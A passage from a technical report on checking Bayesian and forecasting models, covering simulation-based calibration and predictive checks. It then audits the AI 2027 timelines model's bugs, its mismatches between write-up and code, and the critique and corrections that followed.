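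The ranks are uniform only when pooled over all datasets, because the errors at high and low values of y cancel. When y is high, the true value tends to be high too and to rank above most of the prior draws, and when y is low, the true value tends to rank below most of them.

*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2023) closed this gap by ranking quantities that depend on the data as well as the parameters, and it particularly recommends the likelihood. The tester computes p(y | θ) for the true value and for each posterior draw, then ranks the true value's likelihood among the others. In the normal example, a value of θ has a higher likelihood the closer it is to y. The true value produced y, so its likelihood is higher than that of a random draw from the prior about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a draw from the correct posterior.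 With 99 draws from the prior, the average rank is about 69 instead of 49.5, and the histogram rises steeply to the right.

Modrák and colleagues tried this on a model with two correlated parameters and three data points. When the program returned the prior instead of the posterior, the likelihood revealed the fault after a few simulations. When it skipped only the first data point, about 20 simulations were enough. But with 20 data points, one of which the program skipped, the posterior was so close to correct that the likelihood of all the data showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the missing point alone still exposed the error fairly quickly. A tester worried about an indexing mistake, such as a loop that starts at the second row, should therefore rank the likelihood of the first row separately.

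Ranking the likelihood also revealed an error in a program that computed each parameter's posterior correctly but lost the correlation between parameters. Ranking parameters one at a time cannot detect this error. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies a Bayesian model to the decisions of language models, acknowledges this limitation. It reports uniform ranks over 999 simulations as strong evidence against many coding errors, but not as proof that the joint posterior is correct.

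SBC can reveal some mistakes sooner through other quantities than through the likelihood. In a case that Modrák and colleagues adapted from a Stan user forum, the model needed proportions in increasing order that add up to one. One of three proposed implementations had an exponent that was off by one in the correction for a change of variables. SBC exposed the mistake much sooner through the first proportion and the prior density than through the likelihood. The estimates were only somewhat biased, and the researchers think an informal look at the results would probably have missed it.

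For any wrong posterior, there is in principle a data-dependent quantity that exposes it. Modrák and colleagues prove this using the ratio of the correct posterior density to the program's, but a tester doesn't know the correct density. In practice, they recommend ranking every parameter, the likelihood and a few quantities that matter for the model's purpose. For a forecasting model, I would also rank the headline number, since an error that barely affects any single parameter can still accumulate there.

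### Checking the fit to the data at hand

Ordinary SBC averages over every dataset that the prior can produce. An analyst with one real dataset, such as someone refitting METR's time horizons with a Bayesian model, mainly wants to know whether the program works on similar data. If the prior is vague, most of the simulated datasets will look unlike the real one. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, therefore classes SBC as a global check.

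Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior SBC*, proposed a version that tests parameter values that are plausible given the real data. The analyst fits the model to those data and draws θ* from the posterior instead of the prior. The analyst then simulates a new dataset from θ* and refits the model to the real and simulated data together. The rank of θ* among the new posterior draws should again be uniform. This works because a posterior can serve as the prior for further data, so the original derivation still applies.

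In their first case study, Säilynoja and colleagues compared two mathematically equivalent ways of coding a model with 50 groups and five observations per group. Ordinary SBC with 500 simulations detected no problem with either version. Posterior SBC, also with 500 simulations, showed that the better version depended on the data. When the groups differed a lot and the observations within them were precise, the first version was well calibrated and the second was not. When the groups were similar and the observations noisy, the first version tended to overestimate how much the groups differed, and the second did better.

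The second case is a model of the hare and lynx populations behind the Hudson Bay Company's pelt records from 1900 to 1920. Ordinary SBC indicated a calibration problem, which came from combinations of parameters that the prior allowed but the records made implausible. Posterior SBC found no problem near the real data. It was also much faster, because it avoided the implausible datasets, which were the hardest to fit. It ran 500 simulations in 2.5 hours, while ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours to run 250.

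In the third case, neural networks had learned to approximate the posteriors of two models of human decision-making. Such networks can fail on real data that differ from the simulations they trained on. Ordinary SBC gave satisfactory results for both models. Posterior SBC, run on two real datasets, found a minor problem with the first model on one of them. For the second model, it found very poor calibration on both datasets in the parameter for the average time a person takes to encode what they see.

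I think these results favour posterior SBC for a published risk estimate based on one dataset. Ordinary SBC is still worth running during development, before the author has seen how the real data affect the answer. Neither version can rule out errors that cancel, although cancellation is less likely when the simulations stay close to the data.

### Bayes factors and false alarms

A Bayes factor compares two models by dividing the probability of the data under one by their probability under the other. Computing it usually requires a difficult integral, and an error can't be spotted from the result alone. *Simulation-based validation of Bayes factor computation* (Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner, 2025) extends SBC to this problem by treating the identity of the model as one more unknown. The tester picks a model at random, draws its parameters, simulates data and has the program compute the probability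 that each model produced them. A related check is whether these probabilities match the frequencies in the simulations. For example, of the datasets to which the program assigns a 70% probability of coming from the first model, 70% should have come from it.

The simplest test uses two models of a single yes-or-no observation, which give "yes" probabilities of 20% and 80%. If a program inverts the Bayes factor, it favours the wrong model every time, but its average probability for each model is still 50%, which matches the prior. A check similar to Geweke's that compares only these averages therefore cannot detect the error. SBC and the direct check on the probabilities both detected it very quickly.

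A more practical test concerned normalising constants, the factors that make a distribution's probabilities add up to one. Modrák and colleagues cite a survey by Tsukamura and Okada, who found that 9 of 21 Stan models with truncated distributions lacked such a constant. Bayes factors computed from those models would have been biased. Modrák and colleagues deliberately introduced an error of this kind, which made one model's probability wrong by a factor of two, and all their checks detected it within a few hundred simulations. Two established R packages, bridgesampling and BayesFactor, passed every check, in one case over 50,000 simulations.

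The paper also describes failures that turned out not to be bugs in the software under test. By far the most common cause of apparent miscalibration was a mismatch between the code that simulated the data and the model the program fitted. In one example, the researchers simulated data with a fixed average and a fixed noise level, while BayesFactor treated both as unknown, so the package looked badly miscalibrated. After they switched to posterior SBC, which made the simulations match the model, the package passed with 10,000 simulations. In another case, the first author spent "an embarrassing amount of time" on a failure that came from discarding unsuitable datasets separately for each model.

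A failed test therefore shows only that the simulator and the fitting program disagree, or that the method of computing the posterior is inaccurate. The tester still has to find out which, as when two independent implementations of a forecast disagree.

*Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) develops a method that uses the simulations to obtain roughly calibrated intervals from a program that fails SBC. Modrák and colleagues caution that recalibration does not work in general. It also seems the wrong remedy for a coding error. Widening the intervals in the normal example would restore their coverage, but the code would still contain the wrong standard deviation, and anyone who reused it would get the same error.

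### Fits without priors

Many fits in AI forecasting use maximum likelihood and have no prior to draw from. A tester can still use parameter recovery, which means choosing plausible parameter values, simulating data from them and checking whether the fit returns something close. This catches many serious mistakes, such as a reversed sign, a wrong unit or an optimiser that stops too early. Säilynoja and colleagues note that analysts usually judge the comparison by eye, without a formal test.

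A coverage simulation provides a formal test. The tester keeps the true values fixed, simulates many datasets, computes intervals from each, and counts how many contain the true values. About 80% of the 80% intervals should contain them. With 1,000 simulated datasets, the standard error of that share is about 1.3 percentage points.

Coverage simulations test the statistical method along with the code. The earlier example used an 80% bootstrap interval for the success rate of an AI system that attempts ten tasks. If the true rate is 65%, the interval contains it about 82% of the time. If the true rate is 95%, coverage falls to 39%, although the code is correct. At that rate, the system completes all ten tasks about 60% of the time. When it does, every resample also contains ten successes, so the interval shrinks to the single value of 100% and misses the true rate. A tester who tried only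 65% would not see this problem, so a coverage simulation should include true values near the extremes, particularly for AI benchmarks, where the best models often succeed on nearly every task.

Bayesian programs need a different standard. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average over the prior, but not necessarily at any one true value. In the normal example, if the true value is always 0, the correct program's 80% intervals contain it 93% of the time, because the prior pulls every estimate towards 0. The faulty program's intervals contain it exactly 80% of the time. A tester who simulated only from 0 would therefore approve the faulty program and look for a bug in the correct one. At a true value of 2, the correct program's coverage is only 43%. When the true values are drawn from the prior, its coverage averages 80%.

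### Errors that the simulator shares

SBC compares the simulator with the fitting program, so it cannot detect a mistake that both contain. Suppose a forecaster fits a Bayesian model of time horizons and takes the prior for the doubling time from the earlier forecast with the misread interval. If the simulator and the fitting program both call the faulty conversion function, they use the same overly narrow prior. The simulator draws the true values from that prior, the posteriors are correct for it, and the ranks are uniform. The forecaster's posterior will still be wrong, because the prior doesn't match the forecaster's beliefs.

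If someone writes the simulator separately and converts the interval correctly, the true values will be more spread out than the fitting program assumes. Talts and colleagues tested an extreme version of this mismatch by drawing a regression coefficient from a prior with a standard deviation of 10 and fitting a model whose prior had a standard deviation of 1, which produced a clear U shape. The misread interval causes a much smaller mismatch, and its effect would depend on how informative the data were. With plenty of data, the posterior would hardly depend on the prior, so the error would be hard to detect but would do little harm.

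Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner favour software that simulates and fits from the same model description, because this prevents the mismatches that caused most of their false alarms. That makes sense for testing whether an algorithm computes posteriors accurately. To test whether a risk model expresses what its author meant, however, I would accept the false alarms and have a second person write the simulator from the published description. This takes less work than reimplementing the whole analysis, because a simulator is usually much shorter than the code that fits the model.

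Even an independently written simulator produces only data that follow the model's assumptions. If success on real tasks depends on something the model leaves out, SBC can still pass, however many simulations are run. To look for such omissions, the analyst has to compare the fitted model with the real data, as posterior predictive checks do.

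## Posterior predictive checks

To run a posterior predictive check, an analyst simulates new datasets from the fitted model and looks at whether the real data would stand out among them. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, gave the idea a formal definition. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, extended it and showed how to compute it for complicated models. The basic procedure is short:

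1. Draw a parameter value θ from the posterior.
2. Use θ to simulate a replicated dataset, y_rep, of the same kind as the real data y.
3. Compute a test statistic T, a number that summarises some feature of a dataset, for y_rep.
4. Repeat thousands of times and see where the real value, T(y), falls among the simulated ones.

The posterior predictive p-value is the probability that a replicated dataset has a statistic at least as large as the real one:

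p = P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y) = ∫ P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | θ) p(θ | y) dθ.

The integral averages over the posterior, and the analyst can estimate it without solving it by taking the share of simulations with T(y_rep) ≥ T(y). A share near 0 or 1 means that T(y), the value for the real data, is unusually high or low compared with the simulations. A maximum-likelihood fit has no posterior, so the analyst can simulate from the best-fitting parameters instead, though this ignores the uncertainty about them.

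### Twenty outcomes with three switches

A well-known example from the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* has twenty yes/no outcomes in this order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

1 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0

The model treats the seven yeses and thirteen noes as independent trials with the same unknown success rate θ. With a uniform prior, the posterior is a Beta(8, 14) distribution, which has a mean of 36%. Gelman, Carlin and colleagues (2003) use the same posterior in their code in *Solutions to some exercises from Bayesian Data Analysis, first edition*.

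The first statistic is the number of yeses. The replicated datasets contain 7.3 yeses on average, and 59% of them contain seven or more, so the model passes. But it would have passed on almost any twenty outcomes, because θ was fitted to match the number of yeses.

The second statistic is the number of switches between yes and no, which is three in the real data. Under the model, two neighbouring outcomes differ with probability 2θ(1 − θ), which averages 0.44 over the posterior. There are 19 neighbouring pairs, so a replicated dataset has 8.4 switches on average. Only 2.9% of replicated datasets have three or fewer. The model fails this check because the real outcomes come in longer runs than independent trials usually produce.

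This would matter if the outcomes were an AI system's results on twenty tasks listed by topic. A run of eight failures might then mean the system lacked one skill. The eight tasks would be closer to one piece of evidence than eight, so the model's interval for the success rate would be too narrow, even though its central estimate matched the data.

A failed check can also suggest what the model is missing. Ladislas Nalborczyk's *Checking the asumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking* applies the same test to attendance at 90 appointments for a psychology study. The record had 28 switches, compared with about 42 expected under the model, and only 0.7% of the simulations had so few. Nalborczyk attributes the runs to the time of day, since people seemed more likely to miss appointments early in the morning, around lunch and late in the afternoon.

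### Choosing what to compare

The statistic must therefore measure something that the model was not fitted to match. *BDA lecture 8a*, a set of slides for a course on the textbook, illustrates this with 66 measurements of the speed of light that Simon Newcomb made in 1882. The variance is a poor statistic for checking a normal model of these data, because the model has a parameter for it. The smallest measurement is better, because the model has no parameter for it and a normal curve may not produce such extreme values.

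For a curve that relates an AI system's success to task length, the overall success rate would be a poor choice for the same reason. Success rates within bands of task length are more useful, and would show, for example, that METR's curve fits badly on very short tasks. I would start with the feature of the data that most affects the headline number.

The analyst also has to simulate how the data were collected. In one of the textbook's exercises, the twenty outcomes come from an experimenter who planned to stop at the thirteenth "no" instead of after twenty trials. The posterior is the same, but replicated datasets now vary in length and always end in a "no". The chance of three or fewer switches rises from 2.9% to 7.1%. Someone checking a fit to AI benchmark results would likewise need to know whether the evaluators fixed the set of tasks in advance or added harder ones as systems improved.

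### Using the data twice

The main objection to posterior predictive checks is that they use the data twice, first to fit the model and then to judge it. Fitting pulls the model towards the data, so the replicated data can resemble the real data even if the model is wrong.

The normal example used earlier for SBC shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the prior is again N(0, 1), the noise variance is 1, and the observation y is 4. The posterior is then N(2, 1/2), a replicated observation follows N(2, 3/2), and the p-value is 5.1%. Before the fit, the model implied that y would come from N(0, 2), which gives a value of 4 or more only 0.23% of the time. The p-value is much larger than this because the fit moved the mean halfway to the observation.

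If the p-values from a correct model were uniform, half would lie between 25% and 75%, and one in twenty below 5%. In this example, 76% lie in the middle range and only 0.2% are below 5%. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) describes such p-values as conservative and warns that the checks therefore miss faulty models. The course notes *Model Checking* state that posterior predictive p-values are uniform when the model is true, which is wrong in general. A very low p-value is stronger evidence against a model than it appears, and a middling one is weak evidence in its favour. The problem is smaller for statistics whose distribution depends less on the fitted parameter, such as the number of switches.

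One reply is that the check is meant to show where and by how much a model departs from the data, not to produce a p-value. Gelman and colleagues take this view and recommend plotting the replicated datasets whenever possible. They fitted a model to deaths among insured people aged 35 to 64, assuming that the death rate rises with age and that the rise never slows. An overall measure of misfit had a p-value of 10%, which would not worry many people. But a plot of the real data over nine replicated datasets showed that the misfit was much more prominent at later ages. The recorded rate falls from 19 deaths per thousand at age 61 to 9 at age 63, which the model does not allow. Li and Huggins object that plots have the same weakness as p-values, since the analyst is still comparing the data with simulations that depend on the same data. I think they are right, but a plot can still reveal a local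 misfit that does not show up in a single overall number.

Another reply is to fit the model to one part of the data and compare its simulations with the rest, as Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) do in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*. They tested this on a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients, enough to fit noise easily. When the prior allowed large coefficients, the model overfitted and its estimates were poor. The held-out check rejected it, but the ordinary posterior predictive check did not.

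Holding data out leaves less for the fit, which is a serious drawback when there are only a few dozen AI systems to study. A check based on a single split can also miss faults. Li and Huggins show that if a normal model assumes too much noise, a held-out check on the average will almost never detect this, however large the dataset. They propose combining the p-values from several splits, which detects subtler faults when data are plentiful. For a forecast, I would hold out the most recent systems instead of a random selection, because the model is meant to predict later systems from earlier ones.

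Cross-validation holds out each observation in turn and predicts it from all the others. This keeps most of the data in every fit, but it can require a lot of computing. Li and Huggins also note that the p-values may still not be uniform.

Calibrated versions keep the original check and correct its p-value. The analyst simulates many datasets from the model, runs the whole check on each, and counts how often the p-value is at least as low as the one from the real data. In the normal example, this would turn the 5.1% back into 0.23%. But Moran and colleagues found that calibrated checks can still fail to reject a wrong model, even with unlimited data. Calibration cannot restore information that the fit has removed. For example, if a model with a completely flat prior fits an average, the p-value for that average is 50% whatever the data are.

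### Checking the guesses before fitting

A prior predictive check follows the same steps but draws the parameters from the prior, so it needs no fit. Stan's documentation treats the two checks as one method, conditioned on no data for the prior check and on the observed data for the posterior check. The analyst looks for simulated data that are clearly implausible. In an example from *BDA lecture 8a*, a model of fine-particle air pollution had vague priors that each looked harmless but together implied concentrations beyond the density of a neutron star. Tighter priors made the range far narrower, but the simulations still included air as dense as concrete.

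The same check works on the guesses in a timelines model. Suppose a forecaster wants to be open-minded and gives the doubling time of the time horizon an 80% interval of 1 to 36 months. The median is a reasonable 6 months, but the interval also implies a 10% chance of at least twelve doublings a year. At that rate, a time horizon of 4 hours today would have been 3.5 seconds or less a year ago. A forecaster who finds that absurd should narrow the interval.

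Running the guesses into the past in this way is called a backcast. A backcast of a forward simulation is a prior predictive check against existing measurements, so the forecaster can compare the simulations with actual numbers as well as with common sense. But if the guesses came from those same measurements, the backcast uses the data twice, as a posterior check does.

Failing a prior predictive check is not always serious. Another textbook exercise has 100 observations with an average of 5.1 and a maximum of 8.1, and a prior so wide that it hardly affects the fit. The posterior predictive p-value for the largest observation is an unremarkable 14%, but the prior predictive p-value is close to 1 because nearly all the simulated datasets are much further from zero. Any real dataset would look strange under such a prior. This does little harm in a Bayesian fit with plenty of data, but a forward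 Monte Carlo model has no data to correct its guesses, so their absurd implications directly affect the forecast.

### Combining the check with SBC

*Simulation-based calibration checking*, a guide from the Bayesian analysis software project ArviZ, presents SBC as a test of the computation and predictive checks as a test of how well the model fits. A model can pass one test and fail the other, and comparing the results narrows down what is wrong.

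| | Posterior predictive check passes | Posterior predictive check fails |
|---|---|---|
| **SBC passes** | The code probably computes the intended posterior, and the model reproduces the features tested. Other models may do so equally well. | The code is probably sound but the model is poor, or the data contain errors. The simulator and the fit may also share a mistake. |
| **SBC fails** | The code is faulty but happens to fit, or the simulator doesn't match the model. Parameter estimates and intervals are unreliable. | The code, the model or both may be wrong. Fix the code first, then repeat the check. |

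Faulty code can still fit the data well. In the normal example, SBC clearly exposed the variance typed in place of a standard deviation, but a predictive check would hardly reveal it. For an observation of 1, the p-value is 33% with the faulty code and 34% with the correct code. The two values are close because most of the spread in the replicated data comes from the noise, which the error does not affect.

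Real data can also expose a mistake that SBC cannot detect because the simulator and the fitting program share it. If both reverse the same sign, for example, their simulations may look nothing like the measurements.

After a predictive check fails, the analyst still has to find the cause. Gelman and colleagues describe a model of a brain scan with 22,464 detector counts. If the model were right, a misfit score above about 23,000 would have been almost impossible, but the score was about 30,000. Their list of possible causes includes wrong values for the scanner's known properties, counts that were not independent, and the division of a continuous image into pixels. In this report's terms, the first is an input error, the second is a specification error, and the third is an approximation made so that the model could be computed.

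### Why a good fit does not choose a forecast

Many models can pass both tests. *Bayesian p-values & model checking* points out that a model can do very well on a predictive check even when much better models exist. This problem is harder for forecasters, because models that give similar results for the past can differ enormously in their predictions.

Suppose the time horizon rose from 15 minutes to 4 hours over the past two years, which is four doublings in 24 months. In one model, every doubling takes 6 months. In another, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the last four also add up to 24 months. The two curves are never more than 14% apart over those two years. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was far wider than that, so no predictive check on such measurements could tell the two models apart. Holding out the latest systems would not help much, for the same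 reason.

Extended to 4,096 hours, ten doublings away, the first curve gives 60 months and the second gives 30. The choice between the models must depend on reasons for expecting progress to speed up, such as AI doing more of the research, and on whether the equations express those reasons correctly.

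## The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project's April 2025 *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) also considers both steady and shrinking doubling times. It assigns 45% to 50% probability to the time horizon doubling at a steady pace, 40% to 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to each doubling taking 10% more.

The AI 2027 timelines model forecasts when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder". The model defines this as the point when the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. It simulates the path to that point in two ways. Jurkovic and Lifland released the code in *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, with one script for each method and a parameter file that anyone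 can edit.

### Extending the time horizon

The simpler method starts from METR's 80% time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was one of the best public models at the time, and extends it to the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. The table gives the forecasters' medians, with 80% intervals in brackets. Task lengths are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
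|---|---|---|
| Present 80% horizon | 15 minutes, with no uncertainty | Same |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Present doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Same |
| Steady, accelerating or slowing doublings | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| Extra time to make the coder fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Same |
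| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Same |
| Research speed multiplier once the coder exists | 8.5 (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 (2 to 20) |

Lifland's figure is ten years, far longer than Jurkovic's six weeks. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month tasks from real work could automate large coding projects. He then raised the six months to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and because the people METR timed were not the best experts and didn't know the codebases.

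Each run draws one value from every distribution. Going from 15 minutes to 10 years takes 16.3 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the total is 73 months. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 37 months. The program then adds the time needed to make the coder fast and cheap.

### How AI speeds up the research

The months calculated so far are months of progress at the 2024 pace, which the model calls "2024-months". The program converts them to calendar time by assuming that better AI makes research faster. It moves forward one day at a time and works out a multiplier on the speed of algorithmic research:

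multiplier = m₀ × (m₁ ÷ m₀)^(p ÷ P).

Here m₀ is the multiplier at the start, about 1.1, and m₁ is the multiplier once the superhuman coder exists, 8.5 at Lifland's median. P is the total progress required and p is the progress made so far. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that algorithms account for half of AI progress and computing power for the other half, which AI doesn't speed up, so the overall pace is the average of the multiplier and 1. If the pace is 2 on some day, the simulation gains two days of progress, which raises the next day's multiplier. The run ends when p reaches P, and the program subtracts the lead of internal models over public ones.

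From 2029 the model also slows progress, because the forecasters expected investment and the number of researchers to grow less quickly by then.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second method, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks and decided the benchmark would count as saturated when an AI's average score reached 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6.

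The method begins with a date for saturation. It then estimates how long AI will take to reach 80% reliability on well-specified software projects of about a month, for which Lifland's median was 18 months. After that come six further gaps between benchmark tasks and real work:

| Gap | Lifland's median, in 2024-months |
|---|---|
| Large, complex codebases | 3 |
| Working without ready-made tests or detailed instructions | 6 |
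| Several interacting projects | 1.4 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 |
| Anything else | 5.5 |

The program draws the gaps with a positive correlation, because an AI that struggles with one will probably struggle with others. It then adds them up and applies the same kind of speed-up loop. titotal found that, with Lifland's inputs, removing the loop makes this method's median four years later.

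### A multiplier below one

The published formula interpolates the whole multiplier on a logarithmic scale, so halfway through a run the multiplier is 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the excess over 1, which is the part of the speed that comes from AI. He reasoned that going from a 10% speed-up to 20% is about as hard as going from 100% to 200%. The excess goes from 0.1 to 7.5, with a geometric mean of 0.87, so the multiplier halfway through would be 1.87.

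The two formulas agree only at the start and end of the run. For the table, the superhuman coder is assumed to require 60 months of progress at the 2024 rate, roughly the model's median.

| Progress since the start, in 2024-months | Published multiplier | Intended multiplier | Published overall pace | Intended overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −36 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
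| 15 | 1.83 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 1.87 | 2.03 | 1.43 |
| 45 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 3.05 | 2.27 |
| 60 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 4.75 | 4.75 |

Nothing in the forward part of the table looks wrong. A check that stopped the program whenever the multiplier fell below 1 would not have been triggered in a typical run, because the multiplier starts at 1.1 and rises. But when the published formula is extended backward from the starting date, the multiplier falls below 1 within three months of progress, which means that research is slower with AI than without it.

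titotal found this in June 2025 by running the loop with a negative time step. With Jurkovic's parameters, the speed-up factor for 2022 was about 0.6. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024. titotal suggested that the forecasters had thought a present value of 1.1 would make the model match that estimate, without noticing that the formula also implied values for the past. To get 1.1 today and 1 in 2022 from the published formula, the final multiplier would have to be only 1.17.

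titotal concluded that the equation was unjustified, which would make it a specification error. Calling it a bug required knowing what Lifland had meant. He replied in the comments about five hours after the critique appeared on the EA Forum, but said that he and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo hadn't had time to dig deeply into the part about speed-ups. He also wrote that the critique would not significantly change their overall median, and later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would. By December the group had identified the bug and corrected the write-up.

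Besides the way the original code stored the multipliers, a footnote in the write-up gives a little more evidence for Lifland's account of his intention. It explains that the program draws the final multiplier's excess over 1 from a lognormal distribution, because the multiplier can't be lower than 1. It would be odd to apply that limit when drawing the value but not when interpolating.

The *Response to titotal's critique* acknowledges that the group had not run the backcast before publication and would have found and fixed the bug if it had. The group later tested the intended formula against six people's estimates of how much past AI systems had sped up research, which the group had collected before looking at the backcast. The formula's results fell within the range of uncertainty. This is only weak validation, because all six had either written the project's forecasts or were scholars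 working with the group, and nobody has measured the true values.

The backcast of time horizons was harder to interpret. After the correction, the accelerating curve matched METR's past measurements much better, which the group attributes largely to luck. The steady curve matched the three earliest measurements worse, because the bug had slowed simulated past progress, which compensated for a doubling time shorter than the historical one. titotal's plot of these curves also seems to have been faulty. When the group remade it with similar parameters, the steady curve fitted substantially better.

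### The curve in the published graph

The AI 2027 website illustrated the forecast with a curve of rising time horizons drawn over METR's measurements. Lifland had planned to use a typical run of the simulation but ran out of time, so the group drew a simplified curve instead. Each doubling of the horizon was supposed to take 15% less time than the last, rather than the model's 10%, to roughly compensate for leaving out the research speed-ups.

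The code for this curve also had a bug that applied the 15% to each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon instead of each doubling of the horizon. Doubling a logarithm squares the original number, so the result depends on the unit. A 16-minute horizon becomes 256 minutes if the code uses minutes. If the code uses seconds, the same horizon is 960 seconds and becomes 921,600 seconds, or 256 hours. A unit check is designed to catch mistakes like this.

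titotal noticed the symptom here too, by measuring the graph. The curve took about 1.5 years to go from 8 to 16 seconds and only about a year to go from 16 to 30, a much larger drop than 15%. titotal took this as evidence that the curve had not come from the model. The group found the coding error itself, well after the critique.

This bug affected how people judged the forecast, but it did not affect the median, because the simulation never used the faulty curve. The curve rose faster in 2025 than nearly all of the model's own runs, then reached a similar level at the start of 2027. Scott Alexander, who wrote the scenario's prose, and Kokotajlo both cited new AI systems that landed on or near the curve as support for the prediction, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to tell. The *Response* argues that the mistake understated their case, since the same measurements would have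 been further ahead of a typical run. It is right about the direction of the error, but being ahead for a few months is mainly evidence of a short doubling time, as the group itself says, and tells us little about whether doublings will keep getting shorter.

The graph also had smaller faults. It placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose horizons the group considered too short to be meaningful. Alexander also posted a version that labelled 50% horizons as 80% ones, and he corrected the error when titotal pointed it out.

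### Where the write-up and the code differed

Lifland and Jurkovic's write-up describes fitting a logistic curve to the best RE-Bench scores over time, which put saturation in 2026. The code doesn't contain this fit. Instead, Lifland and Jurkovic each entered an interval for the saturation date by hand. Lifland's runs from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

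titotal first called this a falsehood, on the grounds that the write-up never mentioned the typed-in dates. In fact a table in the RE-Bench section listed them. titotal had been looking at a later summary table, and retracted the charge with an apology, but maintained that the write-up still implied that the fitted curve fed into the simulation.

The group replied that a sentence under the dates gave a reason for departing from the fit, and that two forecasters could not have had different dates if both had used the fit's output. It agreed that the text was unclear and added that the forecasts were "informed by but not only derived from" the curve. The stated reason was that the forecasters expected progress to be slightly slower than the fit predicted, because no new record had appeared in early 2025. That could justify Lifland's late median, but not Jurkovic's most likely date, which was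 in the second half of 2025, before the fit's 80% interval began.

This is a fault in the documentation rather than the implementation, because the program used the dates its authors wanted. An independent reimplementation would probably have revealed the fault, because a simulation that used the fitted curve would have matched neither forecaster's results.

The logistic fit also depended on a guess about the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens. The forecasters set it at 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and wrote that changing it made little difference because a change of 0.25 moved saturation by only about half a year. titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never reach 1.5, and that a fit that estimated the ceiling from the data showed AI already close to the maximum. Lifland answered that such a fit can't be right, because it levels off at about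 0.5 and METR's reference solutions score 1.0. Lifland's argument is stronger, but the original claim that the ceiling made little difference was true only for the values he had tried, and he has since added that qualification.

Other discrepancies were less visible:

- The "exponential" runs grow faster than exponentially in calendar time, because the speed-up loop applies to them too. The write-up now says that the label describes growth before AI speeds up research.
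- The starting multiplier of 1.1 compares research in early 2025 with research that uses no AI, but the program applied it on top of the 2024 pace. The group estimates that AI was already making research 3% to 8% faster during 2024, so the multiplier relative to that year should have been about 1.02 to 1.07.
- The estimate for the codebase gap assumed a doubling time of 3 months. By that stage of an accelerating run, titotal calculated, the doubling time would have fallen to 1.2 months. The group said that this inconsistency might be real.
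- Lifland found a mistake in his reasoning about cost and speed. He had worked out how long it would take for AI to become faster and cheaper, when he needed the time for it to become faster and more numerous. The corrected figures were 0.7 and 1.9 years, depending on the data, compared with the 6.9 months he had used. This is an input error.

The *Response* contains an arithmetic error of its own. It uses GPT-5's horizon of 26 minutes, measured in August 2025, to estimate the doubling time since the model's publication. It counts 3.2 months from April 1 to August 7 and gets a doubling time of about 4 months, in line with the fast recent trend. The interval is actually 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of 5.3 months. The forecast doesn't depend on this estimate, but this is another error that went unnoticed because the result looked plausible.

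### How far the median moved

Fixing the interpolation bug makes a run about 24% longer, by a hand estimate at Lifland's median multipliers. Each 2024-month of required progress takes an average of 0.52 calendar months under the published formula and 0.65 under the intended one. The next table shows one steady and one accelerating run from April 2025, with every input at its median and no slowdown in 2029.

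| | Accelerating doublings | Steady doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Progress needed for 16.3 doublings | 37 months | 73 months |
| After adding 4 months for cost and speed | 41 months | 77 months |
| Calendar time, published formula | 21 months | 40 months |
| Arrival after subtracting the internal lead | December 2026 | July 2028 |
| Calendar time, intended formula | 27 months | 50 months |
| Arrival after subtracting the internal lead | May 2027 | May 2029 |

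The published median of August 2027 lies between the two uncorrected dates, as expected if the model gives both curves equal weight. The correction delays the date by about 5 months in one run and about 10 in the other. It delays the median of the full simulation by 9 months, so the reported effect is plausible.

A much larger change came from revisions to the model. Lifland released an update dated May 2025, and credited Peter Johnson, another outside critic, with suggesting or inspiring all of its changes. Lifland and Jurkovic list the effect of each on the median:

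| Change | Time-horizon method | Benchmarks-and-gaps method |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | +13 months | +8 months |
| Accelerating doublings more likely at longer horizons | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
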